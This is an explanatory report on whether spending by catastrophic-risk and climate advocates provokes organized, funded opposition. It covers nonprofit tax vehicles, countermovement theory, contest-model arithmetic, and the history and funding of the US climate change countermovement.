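# Backlash and organized opposition provoked by catastrophic-risk philanthropy and advocacy

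## How advocacy money works and what counts as provoked opposition

Catastrophic-risk philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce the chance of very large disasters: nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change, or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the money pays for research, and some pays for advocacy, meaning attempts to change what governments do. This advocacy has faced organized opponents with their own funding. One view is that visible spending provokes them, so a campaign undoes some of its own progress. The other is that opponents respond to the policy and would have opposed it whoever financed the campaign. The answer affects a campaign's net return, which is what the spending achieves minus the effect of the opposition it provokes.

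The donors differ by cause. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds pandemic prevention, as did the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Both funders have close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose where giving does most good. Work on nuclear risk relies on a smaller group of foundations, including the Ploughshares Fund, which makes grants from many donors' gifts. Climate advocacy draws on a much wider range of foundations and individuals, most with no link to EA.

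Advocacy money funds activities that range from little-noticed to very public. Research grants pay for reports and for the experts who later testify about them. Fellowship programs cover the salaries of specialists who work for a year or two in a congressional office or a federal agency. Lobbyists ask legislators to support or block particular bills, public campaigns try to persuade voters, and election spending supports or opposes named candidates. An advertisement attacking a sitting legislator, which by law must identify its sponsor, is harder for opponents to ignore than a research report.

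### Legal vehicles and what they disclose

Most research and public education in the United States runs through charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, partly because donors can deduct their gifts. These charities may lobby, but under a rule dating from 1934, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of their activities. The test is vague because the tax code puts no number on the phrase. A charity may instead choose a fixed formula, which the Internal Revenue Service explains in *Measuring lobbying activity*. It allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, and smaller shares after that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $1 million a year may put $175,000 into lobbying, while one that spends $100 million is limited to $1 million, or one percent of its budget. The ceiling still applied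 in June 2026, according to *Lobbying* (2026), a guide for charities from the law firm Venable.

Charities may not support or oppose any political candidate, directly or indirectly. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* calls the ban absolute, and a charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption and owe excise taxes. The ban began as an amendment that Senator Lyndon Johnson offered on the Senate floor in 1954. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* found almost no recorded discussion of it at the time.

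Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, are also 501(c)(3) organizations but face tighter rules. They cannot choose the lobbying formula, and the IRS applies an excise tax to their political spending. They must also list their grants in public tax filings, so a hostile researcher can easily trace a foundation's giving, even though the foundation itself does little that people would call political.

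A donor who wants to push a bill hard will use a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organization. These groups may lobby without limit and may do campaign work as long as it is not their primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2024). They report their political activity on a schedule attached to their annual tax return, which the Congressional Research Service notes must be public. They don't have to name their donors publicly, and the return often appears a year or more after the spending.

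A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a listed donor may be a 501(c)(4), in which case the public learns the group's name but not who funds it. Political spending whose original donors stay hidden in this way is called dark money. Super PACs also report on a schedule, so money that arrives in the last weeks before a primary may not appear in the records until after the vote.

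Both sides of every dispute in this report use these vehicles, which affects the evidence in two ways. First, opponents can react to a donor only if they know or suspect that the donor is involved, and the choice of vehicle largely determines how soon they can find out. Second, if records show no opposition spending before a certain date, that may be only because disclosure began then.

### Three things that people call backlash

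Advocates who complain of "backlash" may mean any of three things. Opinion backlash is a shift of public opinion against a cause because of the cause's own advocacy or success. It would appear in polls and survey experiments. Counter-mobilization is the formation or growth of organized, funded opposition in response to a campaign or the policy it seeks. The evidence for it is in budgets, staff lists and campaign finance reports. Its size can in principle be measured as a response elasticity, the percentage by which opponents raise their spending when advocates raise theirs by one percent. Official action against advocates is a government's use of its own powers against them, for example through a subpoena, a threat to a group's tax status, or a law against foreign funding of nonprofits.

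Any of these can happen without the others. An industry can spend heavily on a race while most voters still agree with the advocates. A congressional committee can demand the records of a small group that the public has never heard of. Evidence for one kind is therefore poor evidence for another. For example, a poll that finds steady public support for AI regulation is no reason to doubt that companies have organized against it.

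### When a countermovement forms

Most of the theory concerns counter-mobilization. In 1996, the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who studied the US conflict over abortion, proposed that opponents organize when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help them. Simin Fadaee sets out these conditions in a chapter of *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), edited by Derichs and Fennert.

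A movement can succeed enough to provoke opposition without winning a law. Fadaee argues that favorable press coverage or a place on a legislature's agenda is enough to put opponents on alert, whereas a movement that seems unlikely to get anywhere rarely draws organized resistance. A lack of enemies may therefore mean that an advocate has little chance of success. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem, writing in 1987, thought that a crushing victory also prevents a countermovement, because the losers see no hope of reversing it. Such victories are rare. Zald and Useem also pointed out that a visible movement shows its opponents that collective action works.

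Money cannot always create popular opposition, because people must also see a threat they are willing to fight over. Meyer and Staggenborg give the example of the tobacco industry, which tried to build a citizens' movement against restrictions on smoking in public. Many smokers supported the restrictions, however, and the popular opposition stayed weak and scattered. They argue that a lasting countermovement is more likely when opponents can present a dispute as one about larger values. A company that wants allies against a safety rule therefore has good reason to talk about freedom or national strength and say little about its own costs.

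In a 1993 study, James Jasper and Jane Poulsen compared three campaigns against animal experiments in which the activists had similar resources and used similar tactics. The activists stopped the experiments in the first case but found it steadily harder to do so afterward. Jasper and Poulsen attribute this to a countermovement by research institutions, which pooled information and coached each new target on how to avoid the last one's mistakes. If they are right, provoking opponents mostly harms later campaigns, and an evaluation that stops at the first victory will miss that harm.

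None of the three conditions depends on who pays for the original movement, and together they are enough to explain opposition. Money can still matter indirectly, by making a movement look closer to success. The theory grew out of the study of mass movements. A trade association with a lobbying budget does not need marchers, so industry should be able to organize more easily than the abortion case suggests.

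### Four explanations and the tests between them

Opposition to an advocacy campaign has at least four possible explanations. The advocates' spending may have alarmed opponents, who then spent money in response. The policy itself may have threatened them. News reports about secretive or very rich donors may have given them a cause or a villain. Or they may have been organizing anyway.

Provoked opposition is opposition that would not exist without the advocacy or its funding. A successful campaign is often the reason there is a bill to oppose, so the estimate should compare the actual opposition with what the same bill would have faced if it had been just as likely to pass without these donors' campaign. Donors could have avoided only the difference by spending less or spending differently. The rest would come with any serious attempt to pass the policy.

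The table shows what one would expect to find in four kinds of evidence if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Timing | Stated reasons | Targets | Places without such advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' money | Opposition grows after the spending, even with no bill pending | Opponents tell their own donors that they must match it | Funded groups and candidates | The same policy meets weaker opposition |
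| Policy threat | Opposition grows as a bill gains support | The cost or reach of the rule | The bill's sponsors, whoever funds them | A similar bill meets similar opposition |
| Publicity about the money | Opposition grows after press coverage, perhaps years after the spending | The donors' identity or secrecy | Named donors and the groups they fund | Attacks on donors are rare |
| Interests organizing anyway | Staff and budgets predate the campaign | General dislike of regulation | Many issues, including ones the donors never touched | The same interests are active there too |

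Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it can mislead badly because both sides may be responding to the same bill. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), a study of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grow during policy fights, and that the side with steadier revenue keeps growing longer. Advocates' and opponents' budgets could therefore rise together, which would look like provocation, even if neither side was reacting to the other. A more detailed record of what opponents did and when can help. Jacques and Dunlap (2025), in *Foundations of climate change denial*, review studies of the books, columns and papers that rejected climate science, and report that output rose and fell with outside events such as pending legislation. That pattern fits a response to policy threats better than a steady response to advocates'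 money.

Researchers can disagree even about when opposition began. Jacques and Dunlap date organized opposition to climate action to 1992, after the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, when the Soviet collapse had left some right-wing activists looking for a new agenda. Their account thus includes both a policy threat and people who were already prepared to organize against something. Other researchers date the opposition to 1989, when a large industry coalition formed. Many of the organizations are far older than either date and took up the issue as it became important, so it is hard to tell from founding dates alone who provoked whom.

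Opponents' stated reasons are the least reliable evidence of their motives. A company facing an expensive rule would rather talk about a billionaire's influence than its own profits, and a politician who dislikes a bill may find it easier to criticize its funders than its text. We would therefore expect public complaints about donors under all four explanations. Internal memos, opponents' appeals to their own donors, and statements that embarrass the speaker are better evidence. The choice of targets is also harder to fake than a stated reason, because opponents have to spend money on it. If they attack a candidate because certain donors back her, even though she has no say over the policy, that is stronger evidence than a press release that they are reacting to the donors.

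The strongest test of whether opposition was provoked is a comparison with other places, where one is possible. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, compared countries' opposition to climate action. They listed 548 nonprofit organizations in 51 countries that had worked against climate action, 350 of them American, and modeled which of about 160 countries had at least one such group in each year from 1990 to 2018. The predicted probability of having one was about 50 percent for countries with the strongest commitments to environmental protection and less than 20 percent for those with the weakest. Leaving out the United States did not change the main result. Countries more dependent on oil income were less likely to have such a group, and the main models showed no consistent link with industrial activity or emissions per person. Having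 a right-wing or populist leader made no detectable difference either. That doesn't fit well with the idea that opponents need political allies, though looking only at the head of government is a crude way to measure whether they have them.

This appears to count against the view that threatened industries organize regardless of policy, but the study cannot separate a reaction to advocates from a reaction to policy. Furuta and Bromley's measure of commitment combines treaties, climate laws and the age of the environment ministry with the number of domestic environmental groups. Each was associated with more opposition when tested alone, and no model compared the effect of the advocacy groups with that of the laws. The study also records whether an opposition group existed, not how much it spent. When Furuta and Bromley counted opposition groups instead, higher emissions per person were associated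 with more groups in some models, as economic self-interest would predict. The order of events is unknown for about half the countries that ever had an opposition group, because 25 countries already had one at the starting point of 1990, partly because the method assigns that year to every older organization.

We apply these four tests to each case that follows, as far as the records allow. The cases share a weakness that Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, identified in protest research generally. Scholars tend to start from a mobilization that happened and work backward to the conditions that must have produced it. The cases here likewise come from campaigns that met opposition. Campaigns that spent as much but provoked no opposition left less of a record, and without them it is easy to overestimate how often advocacy money provokes opposition. Meyer also notes that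 unwelcome policy can by itself mobilize people. US campaigners against nuclear weapons, for example, drew their widest support when government policy looked most hostile to them.

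## When opposition cancels the gain: the arithmetic

A campaign can provoke more opposition and still end up better off than before. This depends on how much money opponents add and how much their money changes the outcome. Economists study this with contest models, in which rivals spend money to raise their chance of winning and nobody gets the money back. The standard version comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 paper on rent-seeking, or spending to win favors from government. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, applies the same approach to election advertising, lawsuits and lobbying.

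### Response elasticity in the contest model

Suppose advocates spend x on passing a bill and opponents spend y on stopping it. The advocates' chance of success, p, is their share of the total:

p = x / (x + y)

Advocates who spend 10 against 40 have a chance of 0.20, whether the unit is thousands or millions of dollars. Now let opponents react, so that y changes when x does. Differentiating gives the effect of one more dollar of advocacy:

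dp/dx = y(1 − e) / (x + y)²

Here e is the response elasticity, opponents' percentage response to a one percent rise in advocacy spending. If e is zero, opponents don't react, and the expression gives the advocates' full gain. Otherwise, the opponents' reaction cancels a share e of that gain. Advocates keep 70 percent of the gain if e is 0.3 and none of it if e is 1. The extra dollar lowers the advocates' chance of success only if e is above 1.

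Suppose the advocates who were spending 10 against 40 double their budget to 20. If opponents stay at 40, the chance rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If opponents go to 60, it rises only to 0.25. If they spend 80, it stays at 0.20, and if they spend 100, it falls to 0.17.

When opponents raised their spending from 40 to 60, they added two dollars for each new dollar of advocacy, but the advocates still gained. A reporter comparing the two sums would probably describe the campaign as overwhelmed by its opponents. A rich campaign with a small opposition, however, can lose its whole gain to a much smaller response. If advocates raise their spending from 40 to 50 against opponents spending 10, the opponents need to add only 2.5 to cancel the gain.

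These results assume that the ratio of the two budgets decides the outcome. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) proposed an alternative in which the difference between the budgets decides it. Opponents then cancel the gain by matching the advocates' new money dollar for dollar, however much the opponents were already spending. In the example, they would only have to go from 40 to 50, an elasticity of about 0.25. Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited contests with full information, and the difference version those with poor information, where a side that spends nothing may still get something. The difference version may fit lobbying, since many bills die without anyone paying to kill them. An elasticity below 1 is therefore less reassuring than the ratio version suggests.

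### How much a self-interested opponent adds

So far the opponents' reaction has been arbitrary. Suppose instead that the bill would cost them V if it passed, and that they spend whatever leaves them best off. They choose y to make V·y/(x + y) − y as large as possible, which means spending until the last dollar saves them exactly one dollar in expected losses. That happens when Vx/(x + y)² = 1, so

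y = √(Vx) − x  and  p = √(x/V)

as long as x is less than V. With a stake of 1,000, opponents facing advocates who spend 10 will spend 90, and the advocates' chance is 0.10. If the advocates double their spending to 20, opponents go to about 121 and the chance rises to 0.14. It would have been 0.18 had they stayed at 90, so the reaction cancels about half the gain.

The opponent's best reply never cancels the whole gain. Its elasticity is (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p), where p is the advocates' chance of winning, and this is always below one half. It shrinks as the advocates' chance improves and reaches zero when the two sides are even. Past that point opponents cut their spending, because the fight is no longer worth what it costs. An opponent who is already in the contest and cares only about this bill therefore has no reason to raise spending by a larger percentage than the advocates do (an elasticity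 above 1). One that does may be worried about later bills or may be getting something from the fight itself. *The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court* describes how groups may seek out conflict because strong opposition makes it easier to attract supporters who want to fight for a cause.

The opponent in this calculation would react the same way to an equally effective campaign run by volunteers. Donors still have to subtract its effect from their return, but they could not avoid the reaction by giving anonymously.

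Advocates could reduce opposition by asking for less. Since their chance of winning depends only on x/V, halving what opponents would lose from the bill helps as much as doubling the advocates' own budget. *Strategic Restraint in Contests* (Epstein and Nitzan, 2000) models a contest in which both sides choose their proposals before they start spending, and finds that each moderates its proposal to weaken the other's resistance. In the paper's numerical example, the challenger of the status quo would ideally set a policy at 0.5 and the defender at 0.05, but they propose about 0.17 and 0.08. The defender's stake falls from 2.025 to 0.125, and the challenger's chance of winning rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 3, though the challenger gains much less if it wins.

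Advocates who expect a reaction may also do better with a smaller budget. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that an underdog who can commit its spending first should spend less than it would if both sides chose at once. Suppose a bill is worth 250 to advocates and would cost opponents 1,000. If both sides choose at once, the advocates spend 40 for a 0.20 chance of winning, and their expected net gain is 10. If the advocates move first, their best choice is to spend about 16. Their chance of winning falls to about 0.13, but their expected net gain rises to about 16 because opponents spend about 109 instead of 160.

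### Entry by an opponent who had stayed out

Everything above concerns escalation, in which existing opponents raise their budgets. A company with a lot to lose may be spending nothing on the issue, because it would first have to hire lobbyists, find allies and learn the subject. Once the threat is large enough to justify that fixed cost, the company joins the opposition with a large budget.

The basic formula needs one change to show this. Hirshleifer pointed out that in the ratio version, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose, so a rich opponent would almost never stay out. Suppose instead that smaller groups are already spending 40 against the bill and do not change their budgets. A company with a stake of 1,000 can join them after paying a fixed cost of 80. It joins if the reduction in its expected loss, minus what it then spends on the fight, exceeds 80.

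| Advocates spend | Company's benefit from joining, before the fixed cost | Company's choice | Advocates' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | Stays out | 0.20 |
| 14 | 77 | Stays out | 0.26 |
| 15 | 83 | Joins, spending 67 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 110 | Joins, spending 81 | 0.14 |

Each dollar of advocacy up to the fourteenth raises the chance of success, which reaches 0.26. The fifteenth dollar cuts that chance by more than half. Further spending raises it again, but the advocates must spend $67 in total to get back to 0.26. An evaluator who measured the response elasticity anywhere below $15 would have found it to be zero.

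Entry can thus turn a gain into a loss even when every opponent acts rationally, which escalation cannot do in the ratio version. Escalation shows up as rising budgets at groups that were already active, while entry shows up as new organizations or first-time donors. The AI industry super PAC that launched in 2025 with $100 million may be an example of entry. A new organization is weaker evidence of entry if its backers were already lobbying on the issue under other names.

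There is good evidence that starting to lobby is costly, so a company that has already paid to start has less reason to stop. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014) found that barriers to entry make firms' lobbying persistent, and confirmed this by studying how firms responded when legislation on the H-1B visa for skilled foreign workers expired.

### Evidence from elections and legislation

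Elections offer the most direct test, since candidates' supporters on both sides must report their spending. *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox, 2026) fitted a model of entry and spending to congressional elections between 2010 and 2020. Super PAC spending by each party prompted offsetting responses, and the net effects were limited. The working paper version (Cox, 2024) simulated the elections of 2010 to 2018 without any super PACs. In the simulation, the average Republican vote share fell by 2.2 percent, though the margin of error just included zero. General election spending fell by only 3 percent, because other committees spent 8.5 percent more.

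The same working paper then simulated a ban on Republican super PACs alone, and the party's vote share fell by about another percentage point. A party can therefore lose votes by withdrawing money alone, even if that money achieves little when both sides spend it. Cox suggests that donors keep giving because they fear the other side's spending will go unanswered. Whether super PACs enter a race also matters in these data, since they spent money in 48 percent of general elections and only 13 percent of primaries. However, the two parties are well matched and have donors ready to respond, so their situation differs from that of a small foundation facing a large industry. Vote shares are also a poor guide to whether a bill passes.

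The evidence on lobbying is thinner. *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process* (Egerod and Junk, 2022) studied opposing camps on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It drew on a 1983 model by the economist Gary Becker in which each side adjusts its pressure to the other's and falls behind if it cannot adjust quickly. A 25 percent increase in a camp's relative size, measured as its share of all the advocates active on an issue, was associated with a 16-point rise in its chance of getting the outcome it wanted and a fall of about 9.5 points in its opponents' chance. That supports the idea that relative strength matters. But because the measure of size already includes any opponents who joined in response, the result cannot show how many did.

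Research on whether groups react to each other's lobbying has mixed results, according to *The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court*. Surveys published in 2000 and 2003 found that groups were more likely to lobby where their opponents were active, and another study from 2000 found that corporations became more politically active in response to unions' advocacy. None of these studies gives an elasticity that a climate or AI safety donor could use in the formula.

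### Where the model is too simple

The basic formula assumes that a dollar spent for the bill has as much effect as a dollar spent against it. But a bill can fail at many points in a legislature, so defending the status quo is probably cheaper than changing it. *Informational Lobbying*, a literature review posted on an online forum, gives 70 percent confidence that lobbying against a proposal achieves more per dollar than lobbying for it. According to emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, firms that expected to lose from the 2009 US climate bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain.

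If each opposing dollar counts double, advocates who spend 10 against their opponents' 40 have a 0.11 chance of success, and doubling their budget raises it to 0.20 if opponents keep spending 40. If opponents do react, they still cancel a share e of the marginal gain, so the double weight makes success less likely without changing the point at which more spending stops helping. Corchón describes a bleaker case, in which both sides value winning equally and face the same costs, but one starts with an advantage. Both then spend the same amount, and each has the same chance of winning as if neither had spent anything.

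The formula also covers only one bill, while organizations last longer. If the company in the table has paid its fixed cost and the advocates then cut their budget from 20 back to 10, their chance is 0.10 instead of the earlier 0.20, because the company now has a lobbying operation and finds it worth using even against a small campaign. It can also use that operation against other bills that threaten it, including some promoted by people who had no part in the original campaign. Part of the harm from provoking the company therefore falls on those people, and the donors who provoked it have little reason to take that harm into account. Jasper and Poulsen found that each later target in animal research was harder to beat, which shows how such losses can build up after a campaign has won.

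Opponents' spending can also fail or backfire. Suppose they double it from 40 to 80 after advocates go from 10 to 20, which should return the advocates' chance of success to 0.20. If half of the new money achieves nothing, the chance is 0.25. If all of the money works as intended but the attack angers the advocates' supporters enough that they give another 10, the chance is 0.27. An industry that spends heavily against a little-known candidate risks this outcome, because the attack can bring the candidate attention and donations.

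## The organizations funded to oppose climate policy

Industry began to organize against climate policy in the United States in 1989, and conservative think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups soon joined. Sociologists call this network the climate change countermovement. Its early years are unusually well documented because researchers have some of the lobbyists' own memos and membership lists. The later years are harder to study, since public records do not name most donors.

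### The Global Climate Coalition and the Kyoto Protocol

The largest early opponent of climate policy was the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers set up in June 1989 as a committee of 16 organizations. In *Advocating inaction* (2022), the sociologist Robert Brulle reconstructed its history from tax filings, congressional testimony, archives and interviews. The coalition listed 43 members by July 1989 and 79 by June 1991.

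Industry had new reasons to organize. In the summer of 1988, NASA climate scientist James Hansen had given Congress a warning about global warming that companies considered alarmist. The Montreal Protocol had recently imposed mandatory cuts in substances that damage the ozone layer, and the coalition wanted to prevent similar limits on carbon. Legislation in Congress already proposed cutting emissions by 20 percent by 2000. Donors may have helped put the issue before Congress, but nothing in Brulle's history suggests that the coalition's founders were reacting to those donors.

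Oil and gas organizations made up only about 15 percent of the coalition's members on average, although the public tends to associate climate opposition with oil companies. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up about 45 percent. All the major oil companies still took part through their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute.

The coalition itself cost little to run. The manufacturers' association paid its costs until 1994, when members' dues ranged from $2,500 to $10,000. The coalition's income rose from just over $400,000 that year to a peak of $1.7 million in 1997, and its recorded spending through 2001 totaled $8.3 million. These sums exclude any money members spent on their own lobbying.

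The coalition lobbied against binding emissions limits before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. When the summit produced a climate treaty without them, the coalition urged the Senate to ratify it. After Bill Clinton's election, it hired a public relations firm to help keep the new administration's climate plan voluntary. In April 1995, governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate binding limits. The coalition regarded this agreement, known as the Berlin Mandate, as a disaster and redoubled its campaign.

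Two years later, as negotiators prepared to meet in Kyoto, the coalition was meeting members of Congress every week. It worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel to build support for a resolution against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The Senate passed the resolution 95 to 0 in July 1997. In September the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million publicity campaign against the treaty. The campaign cost more than all the coalition's recorded spending from 1994 to 2001.

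The coalition tried to fund another campaign after negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, but it raised little money because most members thought the Byrd-Hagel vote and the Republican majority had already blocked ratification. One official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there for it." President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol in March 2001, and the coalition stopped operating that summer.

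Advocates had also helped to shrink the coalition. BP left in 1996, and most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years, under pressure from shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action. Some may have left mainly because the treaty was no longer a threat. Even so, advocacy aimed at the members of an opposing group can evidently reduce organized opposition as well as provoke it.

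This defeat was a serious setback for advocates of binding limits. The Clinton administration never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and the United States never joined it. It is uncertain how much the coalition contributed to this outcome. White House talking points from June 2001 credited its members with influencing Bush's decision, but this was a compliment to visiting lobbyists and so is weak evidence. The unanimous vote in 1997 included senators who favored action on climate change, so the coalition, which had an income of $1.7 million that year, can hardly have produced it alone.

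### The think tanks of the 1990s

Conservative think tanks were a different kind of opponent, and many had fought regulation for years before climate change became an issue. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, a research review, traces the countermovement to a reaction against the environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s the Reagan administration openly attacked environmental regulation, prompting a swift backlash from environmentalists. According to the review, opponents learned from that backlash to attack the science behind a rule rather than the rule itself.

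The think tanks produced much of the published skepticism. Of 141 books promoting skepticism about environmental problems between 1972 and 2005, 130 had links to conservative think tanks, according to a count cited in *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*. Jacques and Dunlap describe an early study of 224 documents on global warming that 14 think tanks issued between 1990 and 1997. The documents mainly argued that the evidence for warming was weak, that warming would be beneficial, and that policies against it would do more harm than good. A later study of 20 North American think tanks and 33 blogs, covering 1998 to 2020, found that the think tanks increasingly argued that climate policies would not work.

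Farrell (2015) mapped the organizations and individuals promoting contrarian views about climate change from 1993 to 2013 and found that ties to elite corporate donors predicted an organization's power within the network. Industry coalitions nevertheless remained fairly separate from ideological groups. Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It's Not Just Oil…* (2019) summarizes Brulle's study of twelve coalitions active between 1989 and 2015, which found that electric utilities were highly influential and conservative movement organizations were peripheral.

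### The $900 million figure

The most quoted number about the countermovement comes from a paper that Brulle published online in December 2013 and in print the next year. He began with a list of 118 organizations and combined their tax records with data on foundation grants from 2003 to 2010. The final sample had 91 organizations, which received 5,299 grants from 140 foundations. Drexel University's announcement of the study, *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, puts the organizations' combined income at just over $900 million a year. Brulle could identify an average of $64 million a year of this, or about 7 percent, as foundation support.

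The Guardian reported the study under a headline that conservative groups "spend up to $1bn a year" to fight climate action, and Drexel University's news page repeated the claim in *Conservative groups spend up to $1bn a year to fight action* (2013). The headline wrongly presented income as spending and counted all of the groups' work as climate work, although the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation, for example, also work on taxes, defense, health care and many other issues. Brulle said at the time that not all the income went to climate activities. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* got this right. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group with an obvious interest in the matter, also got it right and called the headline's claim "false twice over."

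A later study, *Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021), shows roughly how large the error was. It examined 128 organizations from 2003 to 2018. To estimate how much each group spent on climate work, the study used software to sort more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites by topic, then multiplied each group's yearly spending by the share of its documents that dealt mainly with climate or energy. The resulting annual figure was about $36 million, or about 6 percent of the $616 million in total annual contributions, though the paper also gives the climate share as about 8 percent.

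If the same range applied to the earlier sample, $900 million in income would imply about $50 million to $70 million a year for climate and energy. This estimate is rough because the 2021 study covers charities and 501(c)(4) groups but not trade associations, which file under another section of the tax code and may spend a larger share of their money on the issue. Counting documents on websites is also a crude way to measure spending because it misses activities such as private meetings with senators.

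| | Brulle's first study | 2021 update |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2003–2010 | 2003–2018 |
| Organizations | 91 | 128 |
| Money received per year, all issues | Just over $900 million (income) | $616 million (contributions) |
| Identified foundation grants per year | $64 million | About $166 million |
| Estimated climate and energy spending per year | No estimate | About $36 million |
| Share from unidentified sources | About 75% | 74% |

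The $900 million and $616 million figures come from different samples, so the difference between them does not show a decline in funding. Within the 2021 study, total contributions more than doubled, from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018. Estimated climate spending peaked at $57 million in 2012 and then fell, though it stayed well above its level before 2008.

Brulle and colleagues attribute the steady growth in total funding to conservative foundations' long-term strategy of paying to build lasting institutions with a consistent message. Progressive foundations tended instead to finance individual research projects and other short-term efforts. If so, most of this money was not a year-by-year response to climate philanthropy, and the institutions would probably have existed without that philanthropy. Climate advocates could still have influenced how much attention those institutions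 gave to climate.

More recent estimates also depend on how much of the same multi-issue groups' money is counted. An analysis in Truthout found that groups working mainly on climate disinformation received $219 million between 2020 and 2022. Including money from the multi-issue groups could bring the three-year total for climate disinformation to as much as $1 billion, or about $333 million a year.

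### Concealed donors

The 74 percent of contributions that Brulle and colleagues could not trace may include many small gifts as well as large ones, which tax records do not distinguish. Other contributions pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. A donor gives money to the sponsor and advises it on which groups should receive grants. Public filings then list the sponsor as the source of each grant and omit the original donor's name.

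The best-known sponsors in climate politics are DonorsTrust and the related Donors Capital Fund, which together supplied 13.7 percent of the foundation grants in the 2021 study. Brulle's first study found that foundations affiliated with the Koch family, who own an oil and manufacturing conglomerate, and the ExxonMobil Foundation were heavily involved in funding the countermovement from 2003 to 2007 but made no publicly traceable contributions from 2008. DonorsTrust's share of traceable foundation funding rose to about 25 percent over the same period. The earlier donors may have begun to conceal their giving, but the records cannot confirm this because they would not show concealed gifts.

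DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund mattered most to groups that focus on climate and energy. A dozen nonprofits gave $47.8 million to eight such groups, according to Common Dreams (2022). The Center for Media and Democracy reports that the two funds gave the most, $20.6 million between 2014 and 2020, including $13.3 million to the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank known for disputing climate science.

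Ordinary financial firms run donor-advised funds that are much larger than DonorsTrust and harder to monitor, because their grants to political groups are mixed in with gifts to hospitals and universities. According to the climate news site DeSmog, DonorsTrust has distributed about $612 million since 2020, while the funds linked to Fidelity, Schwab and Vanguard have distributed about $63 billion. Sponsors that support climate policy can also pass money to groups that oppose it. DeSmog's *How a 'Pro-Climate' Charity Channelled Cash to a Koch-Funded Think Tank* (2025) describes one case.

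The missing donor names make it hard to tell whether climate philanthropy and advocacy provoked this opposition. An oil company that gives to a think tank has a clear financial reason to oppose carbon limits, while a retired businessman with no energy investments may be acting on principle or out of dislike for environmentalists. Without the names, researchers cannot tell how much money came from each kind of donor or whether donors gave more after a large climate grant became public.

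### Opposition groups outside the United States

The global study by Furuta and Bromley avoids some of these problems by looking at where opposition groups exist, regardless of who funds them. By their count, 25 countries had at least one such group in 1990, and 51 countries, or 26 percent of the total, had one by 2022. The groups appeared in places with little fossil fuel industry, including Burkina Faso, New Zealand and Sweden.

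Furuta and Bromley used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds that a country had ever had an opposition group by a given year. They controlled for income, democracy, oil revenue, industrial activity, emissions and a general measure of how many organizations and social ministries a country had. They measured all the factors a year before the outcome.

The table converts the paper's coefficients for three measures of environmental commitment into multipliers, where 1 means no change.

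| Factor, one model each | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One more climate law or policy | 0.45 | About 1.57 |
| One more year since the environment ministry began | 0.28 | About 1.32 |
| One more international environmental agreement in force | 0.04 | About 1.04 |

The number of domestic environmental groups also had a positive coefficient, 1.62, but its logarithmic scale makes it hard to compare with the others. In the model with no environmental measures, each additional percentage point of national income from oil was associated with about 36% lower odds. This association was no longer statistically significant once the model included the number of environmental groups.

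These multipliers make the practical effect look larger than it is, because the models allow for permanent differences between countries. In the model that combines all four environmental measures, the reported variance implies that these differences account for more than 99 percent of the variation the listed factors leave unexplained. The gap of about 30 percentage points in predicted probability between the least and most committed countries is a better guide to the size of the association.

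Timing also complicates the findings. Once a country has had an opposition group, the outcome stays "yes" for every later year, while its environment ministry grows older and its cumulative count of climate laws rises. Measures that rise over time will tend to be associated even if neither causes the other. Furuta and Bromley partly address this by including the worldwide number of countries with opposition groups, which tracks the passage of time almost perfectly. That removes a trend common to all countries but not one particular to each. Bromley told Stanford University that the groups "tend to emerge after pro-environmental policies are institutionalized in government." The data are consistent with that order for countries whose first group appeared after 1990, but they do not prove that the policies caused the opposition.

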